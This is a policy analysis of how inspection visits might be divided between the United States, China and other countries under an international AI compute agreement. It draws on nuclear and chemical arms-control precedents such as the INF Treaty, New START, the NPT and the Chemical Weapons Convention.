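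Equal exposure of secrets is harder to calculate because secrets have no unit of measurement. Suppose a visit to a Chinese site revealed twice as much as a visit to an American one, since the Chinese government keeps more secret. Equal exposure would then require 28 visits in the United States and 14 in China. If a visit to an American site revealed twice as much, because American companies lead the industry, the numbers would be reversed. Negotiators might use the amount of compute that inspectors see as a rough measure of exposure. Equalizing that amount would mean about 11 American visits and 31 Chinese ones, the reverse of allocating visits in proportion to each country's compute.

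Better technology could make this kind of equality less important. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes systems that check a few agreed claims, such as that certain chips only run finished models, without revealing the models or the data behind them. If a visit exposed almost nothing, it would matter much less to either government which side exposed more. But Amodo builds this kind of hardware, so it has an interest in the technology's success, and its pilot system covers one rack of chips.

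### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two governments never agreed on a number, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

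Daley argues that neither number came from seismology. Suppose a country had 100 unexplained tremors in a year and one of them was a nuclear test. If inspectors chose at random, three visits would give them a 3% chance of visiting the test site, and seven would give them a 7% chance. Good intelligence would raise both chances, but no scientific result could establish that 7% was adequate and 3% was not. Each government had to decide how much uncertainty to accept and how much spying to risk in return.

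People can also use scientific doubts to oppose an agreement. Daley takes an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Setting off a nuclear explosion inside a large underground cavity does weaken its seismic signal, which could help a country hide a test. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheater and treated any chance of successful cheating as reason enough to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep the explosion secret.

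The same could happen with the 12 Chinese visits in the example. An American opponent could assume that China would spread a forbidden run over many small data centers and conclude that 12 visits would be useless. A supporter could reply that so many sites would use a suspicious amount of electricity and employ people who might talk. Better evidence could narrow the disagreement, but the two governments would still have to choose a number.

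### Equal quotas for unequal missile forces

The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave each side the same annual quota of inspections of the other. The quota was 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five (Reagan Library, 1987), or 185 per side over thirteen years. These inspections ended in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

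The treaty eliminated 846 American missile systems and 1,846 Soviet ones, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. If the two sides had divided the first year's 40 inspections in proportion to missiles instead of equally, the Soviet Union would have hosted about 27 and the United States 13. Equal quotas therefore favoured the country with more to inspect, which under an AI agreement would be the United States.

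But the quotas covered only some of the inspections. In an initial 60-day period, each side could visit all of the other's missile bases and support facilities except the production plants. Each side also had to inspect the destruction of the other's missiles, and these visits did not count towards the quota. The Soviet Union had more than twice as many missile systems to destroy, so it probably hosted more of these inspections. The treaty thus set equal quotas for later visits, while the number of other inspections depended on the missiles and sites each country had.

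An AI agreement could copy this by inspecting every declared site once and then giving the United States and China equal quotas. In the example, the first round would take 210 visits in those two countries alone, more than four years' work for an inspectorate that can make 50 visits a year. The two governments would have to pay for a much larger team at the start or accept a much slower first round.

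Equal quotas were also easier to accept because both sides were giving up all their missiles of this kind. After three years, neither was supposed to have any, and inspectors mostly checked that this was still the case. Under most AI proposals, however, both countries would keep their data centers, and the United States would keep several times as many chips as China.

The treaty also allowed each side to monitor one plant continuously. The Americans monitored Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union still assembled a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one. The United States had no such plant, so the treaty gave Soviet inspectors a former missile factory in Magna, Utah, where production of the banned missiles had ended. The arrangement was equal in form, but only the Americans were watching a working assembly line. Soviet leaders may have valued equal treatment in itself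 or wanted a presence in the United States for other reasons. If both countries had stopped assembling missiles with stages resembling those of banned ones for a year, both would have lost the right to monitor a plant.

An AI agreement could include a similar exchange, with Chinese inspectors living near Colossus 2 and American inspectors near Horinger. Each country would host one team, but Colossus 2 has about 18 times as much compute as Horinger. China would probably learn more than the United States would, unless Horinger did work that American intelligence agencies could not observe any other way.

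The INF Treaty also covered missiles in allied countries. Each side could inspect the other's bases there, but could use no more than half of its annual quota in any one allied country. The same approach for AI would require a decision about which country's total a visit to a data center abroad counts against. Either government could argue that a visit to the cluster Oracle runs for ByteDance in Malaysia should count against the other's total. If the 42 visits were divided by the nationality of chip owners, 39 would go to American companies and 3 to Chinese ones, based on Epoch AI's ownership estimates.

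### New START and the end of mutual inspections

New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, entered into force in February 2011. It set the same limits for the United States and Russia, including 1,550 deployed warheads each, so equal inspection quotas were a natural choice. Each side could conduct 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones (US State Department, Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, 2012).

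The United States and Russia did not always use all their inspections under New START. By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had carried out 14 and Russia 12, according to the official count in *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. An equal quota gives both governments the same opportunity, but one may have less money for inspections or less interest in what they would reveal.

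Negotiators had agreed on equal numbers of inspections for New START, but the American public debate was about how much of the other side's force those inspections would cover. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, so it appeared to provide less verification. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the treaty, replied that the 18 inspections had to cover only 35 Russian sites, whereas START I had covered 70 sites in Russia and three other former Soviet republics. The annual rate therefore rose from 0.4 inspections per site to about 0.5. The Center also argued that each of the ten visits to sites with deployed weapons accomplished as much as two earlier inspections. By that count, the 18 inspections were equivalent to 28 under START I, or 0.8 per site, twice the earlier rate.

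The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections by mutual agreement in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. When the United States gave notice of an inspection in August 2022, Russia refused, claiming that restarting inspections would give the United States "unilateral advantages", according to the Arms Control Association. Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that Moscow complained about its own access to American facilities. Russia also relied on a rule allowing temporary exemptions for certain facilities, but applied it to every Russian site the treaty covered.

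Equal quotas had therefore not guaranteed reciprocity. A right to 18 visits is of little use if inspectors can't get into the country, or if they see less than the other side's inspectors do. Under an AI agreement, China might have the right to 21 visits to American sites but struggle to get visas for chip experts whom Washington suspected of spying. Negotiators would probably need to set rules for visas, flights and equipment as well as the number of visits.

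President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections, as NTI's *The End of New START* recounts. In its next three annual reports, the State Department found no large Russian breach but could not confirm that Russia was complying with the treaty's warhead limit. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

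The American response was also reciprocal, since each side denied the other what it had been denied. It put pressure on Russia but also left both countries without inspectors to correct their worst assumptions about each other. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's nuclear sites in the near future. It suggests that states could instead make their weapons easier for satellites to count. This would work less well for AI, because satellites reveal little about what chips are doing.

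### What each government would probably demand

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, a larger gap than negotiators faced in either the INF Treaty or New START. The demands below are mostly inferences from that gap and from how the two governments have behaved in nuclear talks.

The United States would have reason to ask for equal numbers of visits. In the example, that would mean 21 inspections at home, instead of 30 or 37, and 21 in China. Its response to Russia also suggests that Washington regards access as an exchange and would close its data centers to inspectors if China did the same. But this evidence comes from a nuclear treaty with a different country, and an American government that was very worried about Chinese AI might open more sites than China did.

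China would have the opposite interest. If visits followed compute, it would host only five and the United States would host 37. Some evidence suggests that Beijing would argue from its smaller size. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said on the day New START expired that China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations for now because its forces were not on the level of the American or Russian ones. The US Defense Department put the Chinese stockpile in the low 600s of warheads. But Beijing used the difference as a reason to stay out of the negotiations altogether, which goes further than asking for fewer inspections.

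China would probably also ask for something in return, most likely looser American controls on chip exports. It has connected arms control with trade before. In 2024, it suspended talks with the United States on nuclear stability in response to American arms sales to Taiwan and new trade restrictions. It is an inference, but a fairly strong one, that China would demand more chips in exchange for inspections, because an agreement that counted chips would make the American advantage official while export controls helped preserve it.

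American officials might refuse to discuss inspections and exports together, arguing that selling China more chips would give inspectors more to watch. Chinese officials could answer that legal imports come with records that smuggled chips lack. Both arguments are reasonable, but they don't determine how much compute China should have.

Scher and colleagues also expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. They think intelligence agencies could probably find hidden data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The United States may be the more suspicious of the two because outsiders know the locations of so few Chinese chips. This gap in public knowledge isn't evidence that China would break an agreement.

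Declaring fewer sites would reduce a country's inspections under some meanings of reciprocity but not others. Suppose China declared only 40 of its 60 data centers. Under equal coverage, inspectors would make 33 visits in the United States and 9 in China, three fewer in China than if it had declared every site, and the 20 undeclared sites could not be selected for inspection. If visits followed compute, hiding chips would lower China's total in the same way. With equal numbers, China would still host 21 visits however few sites it declared. Washington might therefore prefer equal numbers even if it cared more about detection than about its own burden.

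Routine visits don't reach hidden sites, so the United States would probably also want the right to make challenge inspections, and it might accept more routine visits at home in exchange. China could demand the same right, and American companies would then have to prepare for Chinese requests to enter unlisted data centers.

### Whether the leading country gains from mutual warning

Equal access may be worth more to one country than to the other. The agreement Daley proposes sets no limit on AI development, and its advance declarations only warn each side of what the other is about to build. Daley argues that a country behind in AI would welcome the warning, but a leader might lose by it. If a large enough lead could become permanent, the warning would give the rival time to respond before that happened.

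A simple comparison makes the leader's choice clearer. Let *p* be the chance that its lead would become permanent without an agreement, and *A* the value it would lose because the rival had been warned. Let *q* be the chance that the rival would surprise it with an advance of its own, and *S* the damage that a warning would prevent. The leader gains from mutual warning only if:

*qS* > *pA*

Suppose *p* is 10%, *A* is 50 and *S* is 40, in any unit of value. Warning then causes the leader an expected loss of 5. If the chance of a surprise is 5%, warning prevents an expected loss of only 2, so the leader should refuse. If the chance is 20%, warning prevents an expected loss of 8, so the leader should accept. The country that is behind benefits from both effects, because it learns of the leader's plans in time and a permanent lead becomes less likely.

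The main reply is that a country in the lead can't be sure of staying ahead. Daley thinks mutual warning makes sense when both countries expect to continue developing AI, neither expects a small lead to last, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped development on its own, the closest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. By that estimate, the American lead in capability was much less secure than the American lead in chips.

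Improving algorithms give the United States, as the leader, another reason to want warning of Chinese projects. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took seven units of compute to train would take one unit about 21 months later. China could then match today's largest American projects with its much smaller stock of chips. The United States would benefit from the same progress and could still be ahead, but it would have less time to notice a Chinese project that crossed a dangerous level of capability.

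Scher and colleagues would go further, because they believe that superintelligence built with present methods would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. If they are right, *A* is close to zero, since a permanent lead would be worth nothing to the leader. A government that saw AI mainly as a source of military and economic power would reject this, and might then demand better terms for sharing information, such as more visits in China, or refuse to share it.

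Much depends on what American officials believe about *p*, which may change. A breakthrough that made a lasting advantage seem possible could lead Washington to reject inspections it had accepted a year earlier, and it would make Beijing want them more. Daley concludes that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint if the two countries don't already have one.

### Inspecting each other or using a neutral body

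The treaties with equal quotas used inspectors from the two governments. An AI agreement could do the same, or it could use an international body like the OPCW. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the parties inspected each other in 95% of the bilateral cases in their data. Inspectors from an international institution appeared in 4.9% of bilateral cases and 47.4% of multilateral ones, which would fit 3 of 61 and 18 of 38, given the total of 99 arrangements.

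The large difference shows which arrangements governments chose, but not which worked best. The same few pairs of countries, especially the United States and the Soviet Union, signed many of the bilateral nuclear treaties, so the cases are probably not independent. Even among multilateral arrangements, slightly more than half did not use inspectors from an institution.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the difficulty of coordinating many inspectors. Two countries need only two inspection programmes, one in each direction. In the invented agreement with 22 members, every country would need a programme for each of the other 21, making 462 in total. A neutral inspectorate avoids this, and governments would find it harder to dismiss its findings as politically motivated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend a new international body for an AI treaty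 with many members.

The treaty could have many members, but 84% of the visits would take place in the United States and China. Coordinating hundreds of programmes would hardly be a problem for those visits. The two governments may also trust their own experts more than officials from an international body. But the treaty's other members would have little reason to accept one government's report that the other was cheating.

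What reciprocity means also depends on who does the inspecting. If the two governments inspect each other, each has a quota of visits, and quotas of 21 and 5 look unequal. If a neutral body inspects both countries, neither government has a quota. The body can choose sites by risk or coverage, and each country's total depends on where those sites are. This could make it easier for the United States to accept 30 visits while China receives 12, though American critics could still point to the difference.

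A neutral body could also reduce the exposure of secrets if its inspectors came from other countries and reported only whether the host was complying. The United States and China would still have to trust those inspectors not to pass on what they saw. The two countries might also disagree about who should be in charge of inspections. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, found that American and Chinese policy statements differ over the role of bodies such as the United Nations. They also took a speech by Vice President JD Vance in February 2025 as a sign that the Trump administration might prefer to move away from multilateral governance. Such a move could make it more likely that the two countries would inspect each other directly, or that there would be no inspections at all.

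Intelligence agencies would keep watching under either system. All ten clauses in the Uppsala data that protect national technical means from interference come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. The INF Treaty contains both. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think similar protection in a multilateral AI treaty would be new and useful. This protection would probably help the countries with the best satellites most, so smaller members might want access to some of the results.

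### How one draft treaty combines the two

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an international Coalition Technical Body would receive declarations, track chips and coordinate monitoring. The United States and China would also each run an independent programme to check compliance, using their own intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues believe both governments would insist on reaching their own conclusions.

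The technical body would be less neutral than the OPCW. Its director would answer to the two-country Executive Council, and either government could veto the body's decisions. The council's members would also fund the regular budget. American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers in other countries and could work as permanent auditors inside high-risk organisations. Other member countries would take part in monitoring, but they would depend heavily on the judgment of the two countries with the most chips.

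The two governments would have equal powers despite their unequal compute. Either country's inspectors could refuse a medium-sized training run (10²² to 10²⁴ operations) or demand changes to it. If American companies proposed seven times as many such runs as Chinese companies, China would have seven times as many opportunities to delay American work as the United States would have to delay Chinese work. Scher and colleagues include no rule to balance this.

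Because the draft requires continuous monitoring at all but the smallest clusters, coverage would be 100% in both countries, and the governments would not need to divide a limited number of routine visits. The United States would still have far more equipment and inspectors on its territory, so equal coverage would place a heavier burden on it than on China, as in the example with 30 visits and 12.

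The draft deals less well with secrets. Inspectors on a challenge inspection may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered. This would reassure each government that the body was not protecting the other, but it would also give each a detailed record of its rival's chips. Daley proposes filtering such information, so a real agreement would have to give up some of the sharing or some of the filtering.

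Scher and colleagues would allow inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centers, and use more automatic monitoring there instead. They acknowledge that governments might consider different rules for different sites unfair, which could weaken support for the agreement. If China classified a larger share of its data centers as sensitive than the United States did, the two countries would have the same formal inspection rights, but the United States would see less.

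## Whether a concentrated inspection burden is fair

A government could object that inspection rules treat countries differently, for example by exempting one country's sites but not another's. It could also object that the same rules lead to more inspections in one country than in others. If an agreement opened every data center above 60,000 H100-equivalents to inspectors, a Norwegian site that grew past that size would have to admit them just as a Texas site would. Most inspectors would still go to the United States, because most large sites are there.

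A rule that applies equally to every country can still be unfair, because negotiators can choose terms that favor some countries. A 400-megawatt threshold, for example, would cover Malaysia but neither of the two best-documented Chinese sites. If negotiators chose it, other countries could reasonably ask what 400 megawatts has to do with the danger.

### Risk and sovereignty

The main argument for concentrating inspections has three premises:

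1. The agreement exists to prevent dangerous uses of AI, such as a forbidden training run.
2. A developer needs a large number of chips to carry out such a run.
3. Inspectors should go where they can prevent the most danger.

So the countries with most of the compute should receive most of the visits. Belfield adds that a compute threshold exempts small developers, and that complying would cost those above it a small fraction of what they spend on development.

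Someone could accept all this and still reject a ratio of seven American visits to one Chinese visit. Compute measures what a country could do, not what it is likely to do. Extra chips also add less danger once a country has enough for a forbidden run. Suppose a run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents for three months, and the world has 20 million. By Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share, the United States could carry out 144 runs at once and China 20. If a single run could cause a catastrophe, it would be odd to call the United States seven times as dangerous as China.

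But inspectors need a measure that both governments can check, such as the number of chips. Neither government would accept the other's estimate of how likely it was to cheat. The objection is a reason to give every site capable of a forbidden run the same chance of a visit, wherever it is. In the hypothetical agreement with 250 data centers and 50 visits a year, the United States would receive 30 visits and China 12. Risk therefore justifies concentrating inspections, though not necessarily in proportion to chips.

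A government that disliked this result could appeal to sovereignty. States have equal standing in international law, and an inspection lets foreigners into places the host government would otherwise control. The government could therefore argue that a treaty should not intrude on one member more than on another.

If fairness means an equal number of visits to each country, the results are strange. Inspectors in the invented agreement could visit both sites in each of the 20 small countries every year, but would then have only ten visits left for the 210 sites in the United States and China. The CWC partly follows this approach, but a missed chemical plant usually matters much less than a missed data center.

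Sovereign equality more plausibly means that every state agrees to the same rules. A country that hosts 30 visits because it has 150 sites has no lower legal standing than a country with two sites and few visits. Sovereignty is a stronger objection when a treaty gives named countries special rights, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does. Its Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China. On this argument, the smaller members would have a stronger complaint than those two countries, even though the two would host most of the inspectors.

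### Profit and competition

Some people would ask the leading AI countries to pay for inspections as well as host them. AI could harm people in countries that have no large data centers, while American and Chinese companies can expect much of the profit. A business that profits from exposing others to a risk ordinarily owes them some assurance that it is controlling that risk, so the leading AI countries should pay for that assurance.

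Billing by location can miss those who profit, because chips and profits are often in different countries. Oracle runs a cluster in Malaysia for ByteDance, so billing by location would charge Malaysia for a business that mostly enriches American and Chinese companies. Billing the owners of the chips would come closer to charging those who profit. If inspections cost €33.2 million a year, the five largest American owners would pay over €23 million. Chinese companies would pay about €1.7 million, half of what China would pay if the bill followed location.

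However, owners share the benefits with developers who rent the chips and customers around the world who use the models, and every country gains if inspections prevent a disaster. The argument therefore supports charging the industry a large share of the cost, but probably not all of it.

Nuclear inspections raise a similar question. Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) suggests that the IAEA might divide its future inspection costs according to the work each country requires, but notes that inspections in some developing countries already cost more than those countries contribute. Charging by workload could raise their bills. Charging for AI inspections this way would be easier on poor countries, as long as they had no large data centers.

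Companies have a separate complaint, which is that inspections take up staff time and may expose trade secrets, while uninspected rivals avoid both. An inspected company could lose customers for reasons unrelated to the quality of its products. Companies in similar positions should therefore face similar inspections.

Belfield's point about the low cost of compliance is a good reply about money but doesn't address secrets, because a leaked training method could be worth far more than a company's inspection costs. A lottery among all declared sites would treat rivals fairly in the long run but not every year. If two competitors each had 10 of the 250 sites, each could expect two visits a year but would have about a 10% chance of receiving none. A rival in a country outside the agreement would never be inspected, which would give it a more serious and lasting advantage.

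### Why West Germany and Japan complained

In 1967, fear of uninspected competitors became a serious obstacle to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. It requires all other members, but not these five, to accept IAEA "safeguards" (inspections and checks of nuclear accounts) on all their peaceful nuclear activities.

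The NPT's rules are unequal, and the countries with nuclear weapons have the lighter burden. One reason, as Arms Control Wonk explains, is that many of the treaty's advocates mainly wanted to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and inspecting the countries that already had them would do little towards that. Under most AI proposals, by contrast, the rules would be similar for everyone, and the countries with the most powerful technology would host most of the inspectors.

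Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that inspections would hurt their industries. The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation writes in *Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency* that they feared inspectors would make their plants run less efficiently and learn industrial secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states faced neither problem. According to a secret American report of the period, held by the National Security Archive, West Germany worried that inspectors from Communist countries would engage in industrial espionage. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, raised the subject in Washington in February 1967.

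Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian diplomat, worried that France might escape inspection and attract nuclear investment as a result, according to a history of the negotiations released by the U.S. Department of State. An American official doubted that investors would move money for that reason. Canada had also called the arrangement discriminatory, but in September 1967 it was prepared to reconsider if the United States and the United Kingdom publicly promised to accept safeguards on their own peaceful nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused to accept any on its own.

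On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those with "direct national security significance". According to a newspaper report from the time, held in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, the offer covered more than 80 American reactors. The United Kingdom announced a similar offer two days after Johnson's.

The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation considers the two offers instrumental in persuading the main industrial countries to accept the NPT, and cites public statements by West Germany and Japan about the offers' importance. But West Germany was still undecided months after the negotiations ended, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*.

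### What the offers delivered

The United States and the United Kingdom had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear countries combined. Inspecting every one would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed a cheaper Australian plan, under which the IAEA would fully inspect only plants that had an advanced design or mattered to international competition. The plan kept the part of the offer that dealt with the commercial complaint and dropped most of the rest.

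The American agreement came into force in December 1980, thirteen years after Johnson's speech. Washington listed more than 200 eligible facilities, and the IAEA began with two power reactors and one factory making reactor fuel. It usually switched to different plants about every two years. By the end of 1984 it had selected every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, either for inspection or for a lighter arrangement in which a plant mainly submitted information and kept records. The agreement required the IAEA to take account of Washington's duty not to discriminate between similar American companies.

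The list had grown to nearly 300 facilities by 2020, according to *IAEA Safeguards* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants in the United States. The IAEA had selected about 20 of them in forty years, so most never received an inspector under the offer. In 2020 it was inspecting one, a government store at Savannah River. *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the NRC, counts over 700 inspections at the roughly 20 selected facilities since 1981, an average of about 35 each.

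These inspections verified very little about nuclear weapons. The United States could remove a facility from the list if it took on national security work, and could move nuclear material from a listed plant to an unlisted one. A clean inspection could show only that the material was at its recorded location. Arms Control Wonk reports that the IAEA generally refused to add inspections in nuclear-weapon states unless they had a specific benefit or someone else paid. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1996 that inspecting all the nuclear material in the five states plus India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days a year, more than four times what the IAEA then needed for all its inspections.

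The offers worked better as a response to commercial rivalry, since inspectors did go to the American fuel plants that competed with German and Japanese ones. But they did not end the complaint about unequal rules. The other nuclear-weapon states made narrower offers, and Hiroshima for Peace describes safeguards in China and Russia as more limited than in the United States, Britain and France. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) reports that in 2025 the non-aligned countries, most of them developing countries, were still asking the nuclear-weapon states to accept full safeguards.

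An AI agreement could bring back this complaint if it exempted military data centers. The United States and China would host most of the inspectors, but they would probably also have the most sites to exempt. A country with only a few data centers, all commercial, might have to open them all to inspectors while those two countries kept some of theirs closed.

### Countries with little compute

A country with no large data centers would host no routine inspections, but its people could still suffer from an AI accident or attack. Its case for a say in the agreement is the common democratic principle that people exposed to a serious risk should have some influence over how others control it. Without a seat on the governing body, the country would have to trust reports from the countries creating the risk.

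The United States and China could reply that equal votes would let countries with nothing to inspect send inspectors to everyone else. In the invented agreement, the 20 small countries would have 20 of the 22 votes but only 16% of the sites. They might vote for intrusive inspections because other countries would bear most of the disruption and loss of secrets. One compromise would be to require new inspection rules to win a majority of all members and a majority of the main hosts. Every member could still see and question the inspectors' conclusions.

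Some of these countries may care more about getting AI than about inspecting it. The NPT barred its non-nuclear members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and India refused to sign because it wanted to keep that option. A ban on large training runs would apply to every country, but countries that had never trained a leading model would lose the chance to do so, while the United States and China would keep their experience and chips.

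Nuclear diplomacy suggests that export rules could cause as much resentment as inspections. Hiroshima Prefecture reports that the non-aligned countries complained in 2025 about limits on nuclear exports to developing countries, and had supported a Chinese resolution at the United Nations that called such controls unjustified. Belfield proposes letting countries import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI rules. A developing country could see this as the same kind of restriction. Belfield would also have the agency promote research and share the benefits of AI, but this would ease resentment only if the agency had something substantial to share.

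### Control of the inspectorate

The United States and China might argue that they should control the inspectorate because they would host most inspections. They would admit outsiders to their most valuable data centers and would lose the most if an inspector leaked what was there. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes partway toward this by giving the two governments a veto and responsibility for the regular budget.

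Having more to lose justifies protections such as the right to reject a particular inspector or comment on a report before publication, but not the power to block a finding that the country has cheated. If the United States and China both had that power, other members might suspect them of agreeing to overlook each other's violations. Their rivalry would make such a bargain less likely, but it could suit both if each had a project to hide.

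Wider membership would not remove this problem. According to Wasil, the United States determined in 2024 that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW opened no official investigation, even though almost every country is a member. An AI inspectorate with many members could also struggle to act against one of the two countries it mainly existed to inspect.

Money can also bring influence. All IAEA members pay into its regular budget. The United States, 22 other countries and the European Commission also give voluntary support to its safeguards, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. At a 2013 meeting of the IAEA's board, one member argued that relying on such contributions threatened "impartiality and independence", Arms Control Wonk reports.

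If the leading AI countries paid for inspections, the inspectorate would depend on their money. Under the OPCW's scale of dues, the United States and China would supply 42% of an AI inspectorate's budget. If hosts paid in proportion to their compute, the two would supply 82%, and the United States alone 72%. Washington could then stop most inspections by withholding its payment. A levy collected from chip owners several years in advance would reduce this danger while still charging the industry.

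### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the size threshold would bring more countries into the inspection system. It might also help inspectors catch a banned run split across small clusters, the risk that Scher and Thiergart raise.

Suppose the threshold in the invented agreement were lowered enough to add 250 smaller sites, with 100 in the United States, 30 in China and 120 elsewhere. The American and Chinese share of inspections would fall from 84% to 68%, which looks fairer. But with the same 50 visits a year, the chance of a visit to any one site would fall from 20% to 10%, including at the largest sites. Restoring the 20% chance would take 100 visits a year. The United States would host 50 of them, up from 30 under the original threshold, even though its share of visits would have fallen from 60% to 50%.

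A lower threshold would therefore improve verification only if the budget grew or inspectors treated small sites differently. Small sites could report their chips and keep records, much like the American nuclear plants that only submitted information, and inspectors could occasionally visit them at random. But the reports would still take staff time to process, and the IAEA originally worried that reports from every eligible plant would overwhelm its staff.

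### Inspecting chip factories

Inspections of chip factories would fall on countries that own little compute. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and South Korean companies make much of the fast memory those chips use. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

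Inspectors at the factories could record every AI chip that left and compare the total with what members declared. If the factories had shipped 5 million chips and data centers declared 4.6 million, inspectors would know they had 400,000 chips to account for, though some might be broken or at sites below the threshold. They couldn't learn this by visiting declared data centers. If an agreement relied on security features built into chips, inspectors could also check for those features at the factory.

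This would improve verification, but it would do little to reduce the inspection burden on the United States and China. Someone would still have to check what the chips were used for after delivery. China would also have to open Huawei's suppliers to inspection, or its domestic chips would go uncounted. Factory records would be less useful for the millions of chips already sold, particularly smuggled ones.

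Adding inspections in other countries would lower the share that falls on the United States and China, but that drop could overstate the gain in fairness. Suppose inspectors also made monthly visits to ten factories, all outside the two countries. Those 120 visits a year would reduce the two countries' share of all inspections from 84% to 25%, but the United States would still host 30 visits to its data centers and China 12.

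The supplier countries could also ask why they should open some of the world's most closely guarded factories to reassure others about American and Chinese AI. The best answer is that they profit from selling the chips and have few sites to inspect. Beijing claims Taiwan, one of the suppliers, as Chinese territory and would probably oppose any arrangement that treated it as a sovereign member. Negotiators would need to base access to Taiwan's factories on an agreement that avoided the question of its status.

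### Paying the hosts

An agreement could reimburse companies for the staff time and interruptions that inspections cause. At $500,000 a visit, the Defense Department's highest estimate for a complex chemical site in 1993, 30 American inspections a year would cost $15 million, under 1% of the price of 100,000 H100s. Reimbursement would be fair to smaller operators, but it couldn't undo the leak of a secret, and such a sum seems very unlikely to change Washington's mind about the treaty.

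There is little precedent in nuclear inspections for paying rich countries to be inspected. The United States has instead paid the IAEA to verify that the country was diluting highly enriched uranium, because it wanted other countries to know.

Access to chips would be a more valuable benefit, and Belfield treats it as the main incentive for joining. China and many smaller countries would probably want it. The United States, which would host the most inspections, would gain the least from it because it already has the chips. Its benefit would have to come from knowing more about Chinese AI.

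Rewarding countries for accurate declarations instead of for hosting visits could improve verification. For example, the United States could promise not to use inspectors' records to punish past chip smuggling if China declared the smuggled chips by a fixed date. American officials might resent forgiving the smugglers, but inspectors could then count hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents that China would otherwise have a reason to hide.

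## Whether a lopsided burden could last politically

An inspection system can be fair and still be too unpopular to last. It has to pass three tests, which this section calls signature, consent and survival. Leaders have to sign the agreement. Legislatures then have to approve it, and the agencies and companies that hold the secrets have to let inspectors in. The inspections then have to continue through a crisis, such as an accusation of cheating, a change of government or a collapse in relations.

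The closest evidence on whether a lopsided burden could last under an AI agreement comes from chemical, biological and nuclear inspections that fell, or would have fallen, much more heavily on some countries than on others. These cases are few, and none closely matches two rivals racing to develop the same technology, so they are better evidence of how an agreement can fail than of how often one would.

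### What American consent to chemical inspections cost

The United States signed the CWC on 13 January 1993, according to the Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997*. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) dates U.S. ratification to 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty took effect. Ratification requires two-thirds of the Senate, and the vote was 74 to 26, so the treaty would have failed if eight of its supporters had voted no.

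American chemical companies had a commercial reason to want the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out. Rejecting it would have kept inspectors away but cost the companies sales. An AI agreement would put less commercial pressure on the United States to join, because American companies already design most of the chips that other countries want.

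Congress took another eighteen months to pass the law that put the treaty into effect at private American plants. In July 1999, six and a half years after signature, the Commerce Department was still proposing rules on samples, record keeping and inspections. An AI agreement could hardly wait that long. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about 400-fold in six and a half years.

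The 1998 law, as codified in the U.S. Code, also allows the president to refuse a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The treaty contains no such exemption, though it allows managed access.

Congress also barred inspectors from sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad, although the treaty allows the OPCW to use approved laboratories in several countries so that a result doesn't depend on the host country's chemists. Other sections of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* cover constitutional rights, the government's liability and the loss of export privileges for violators.

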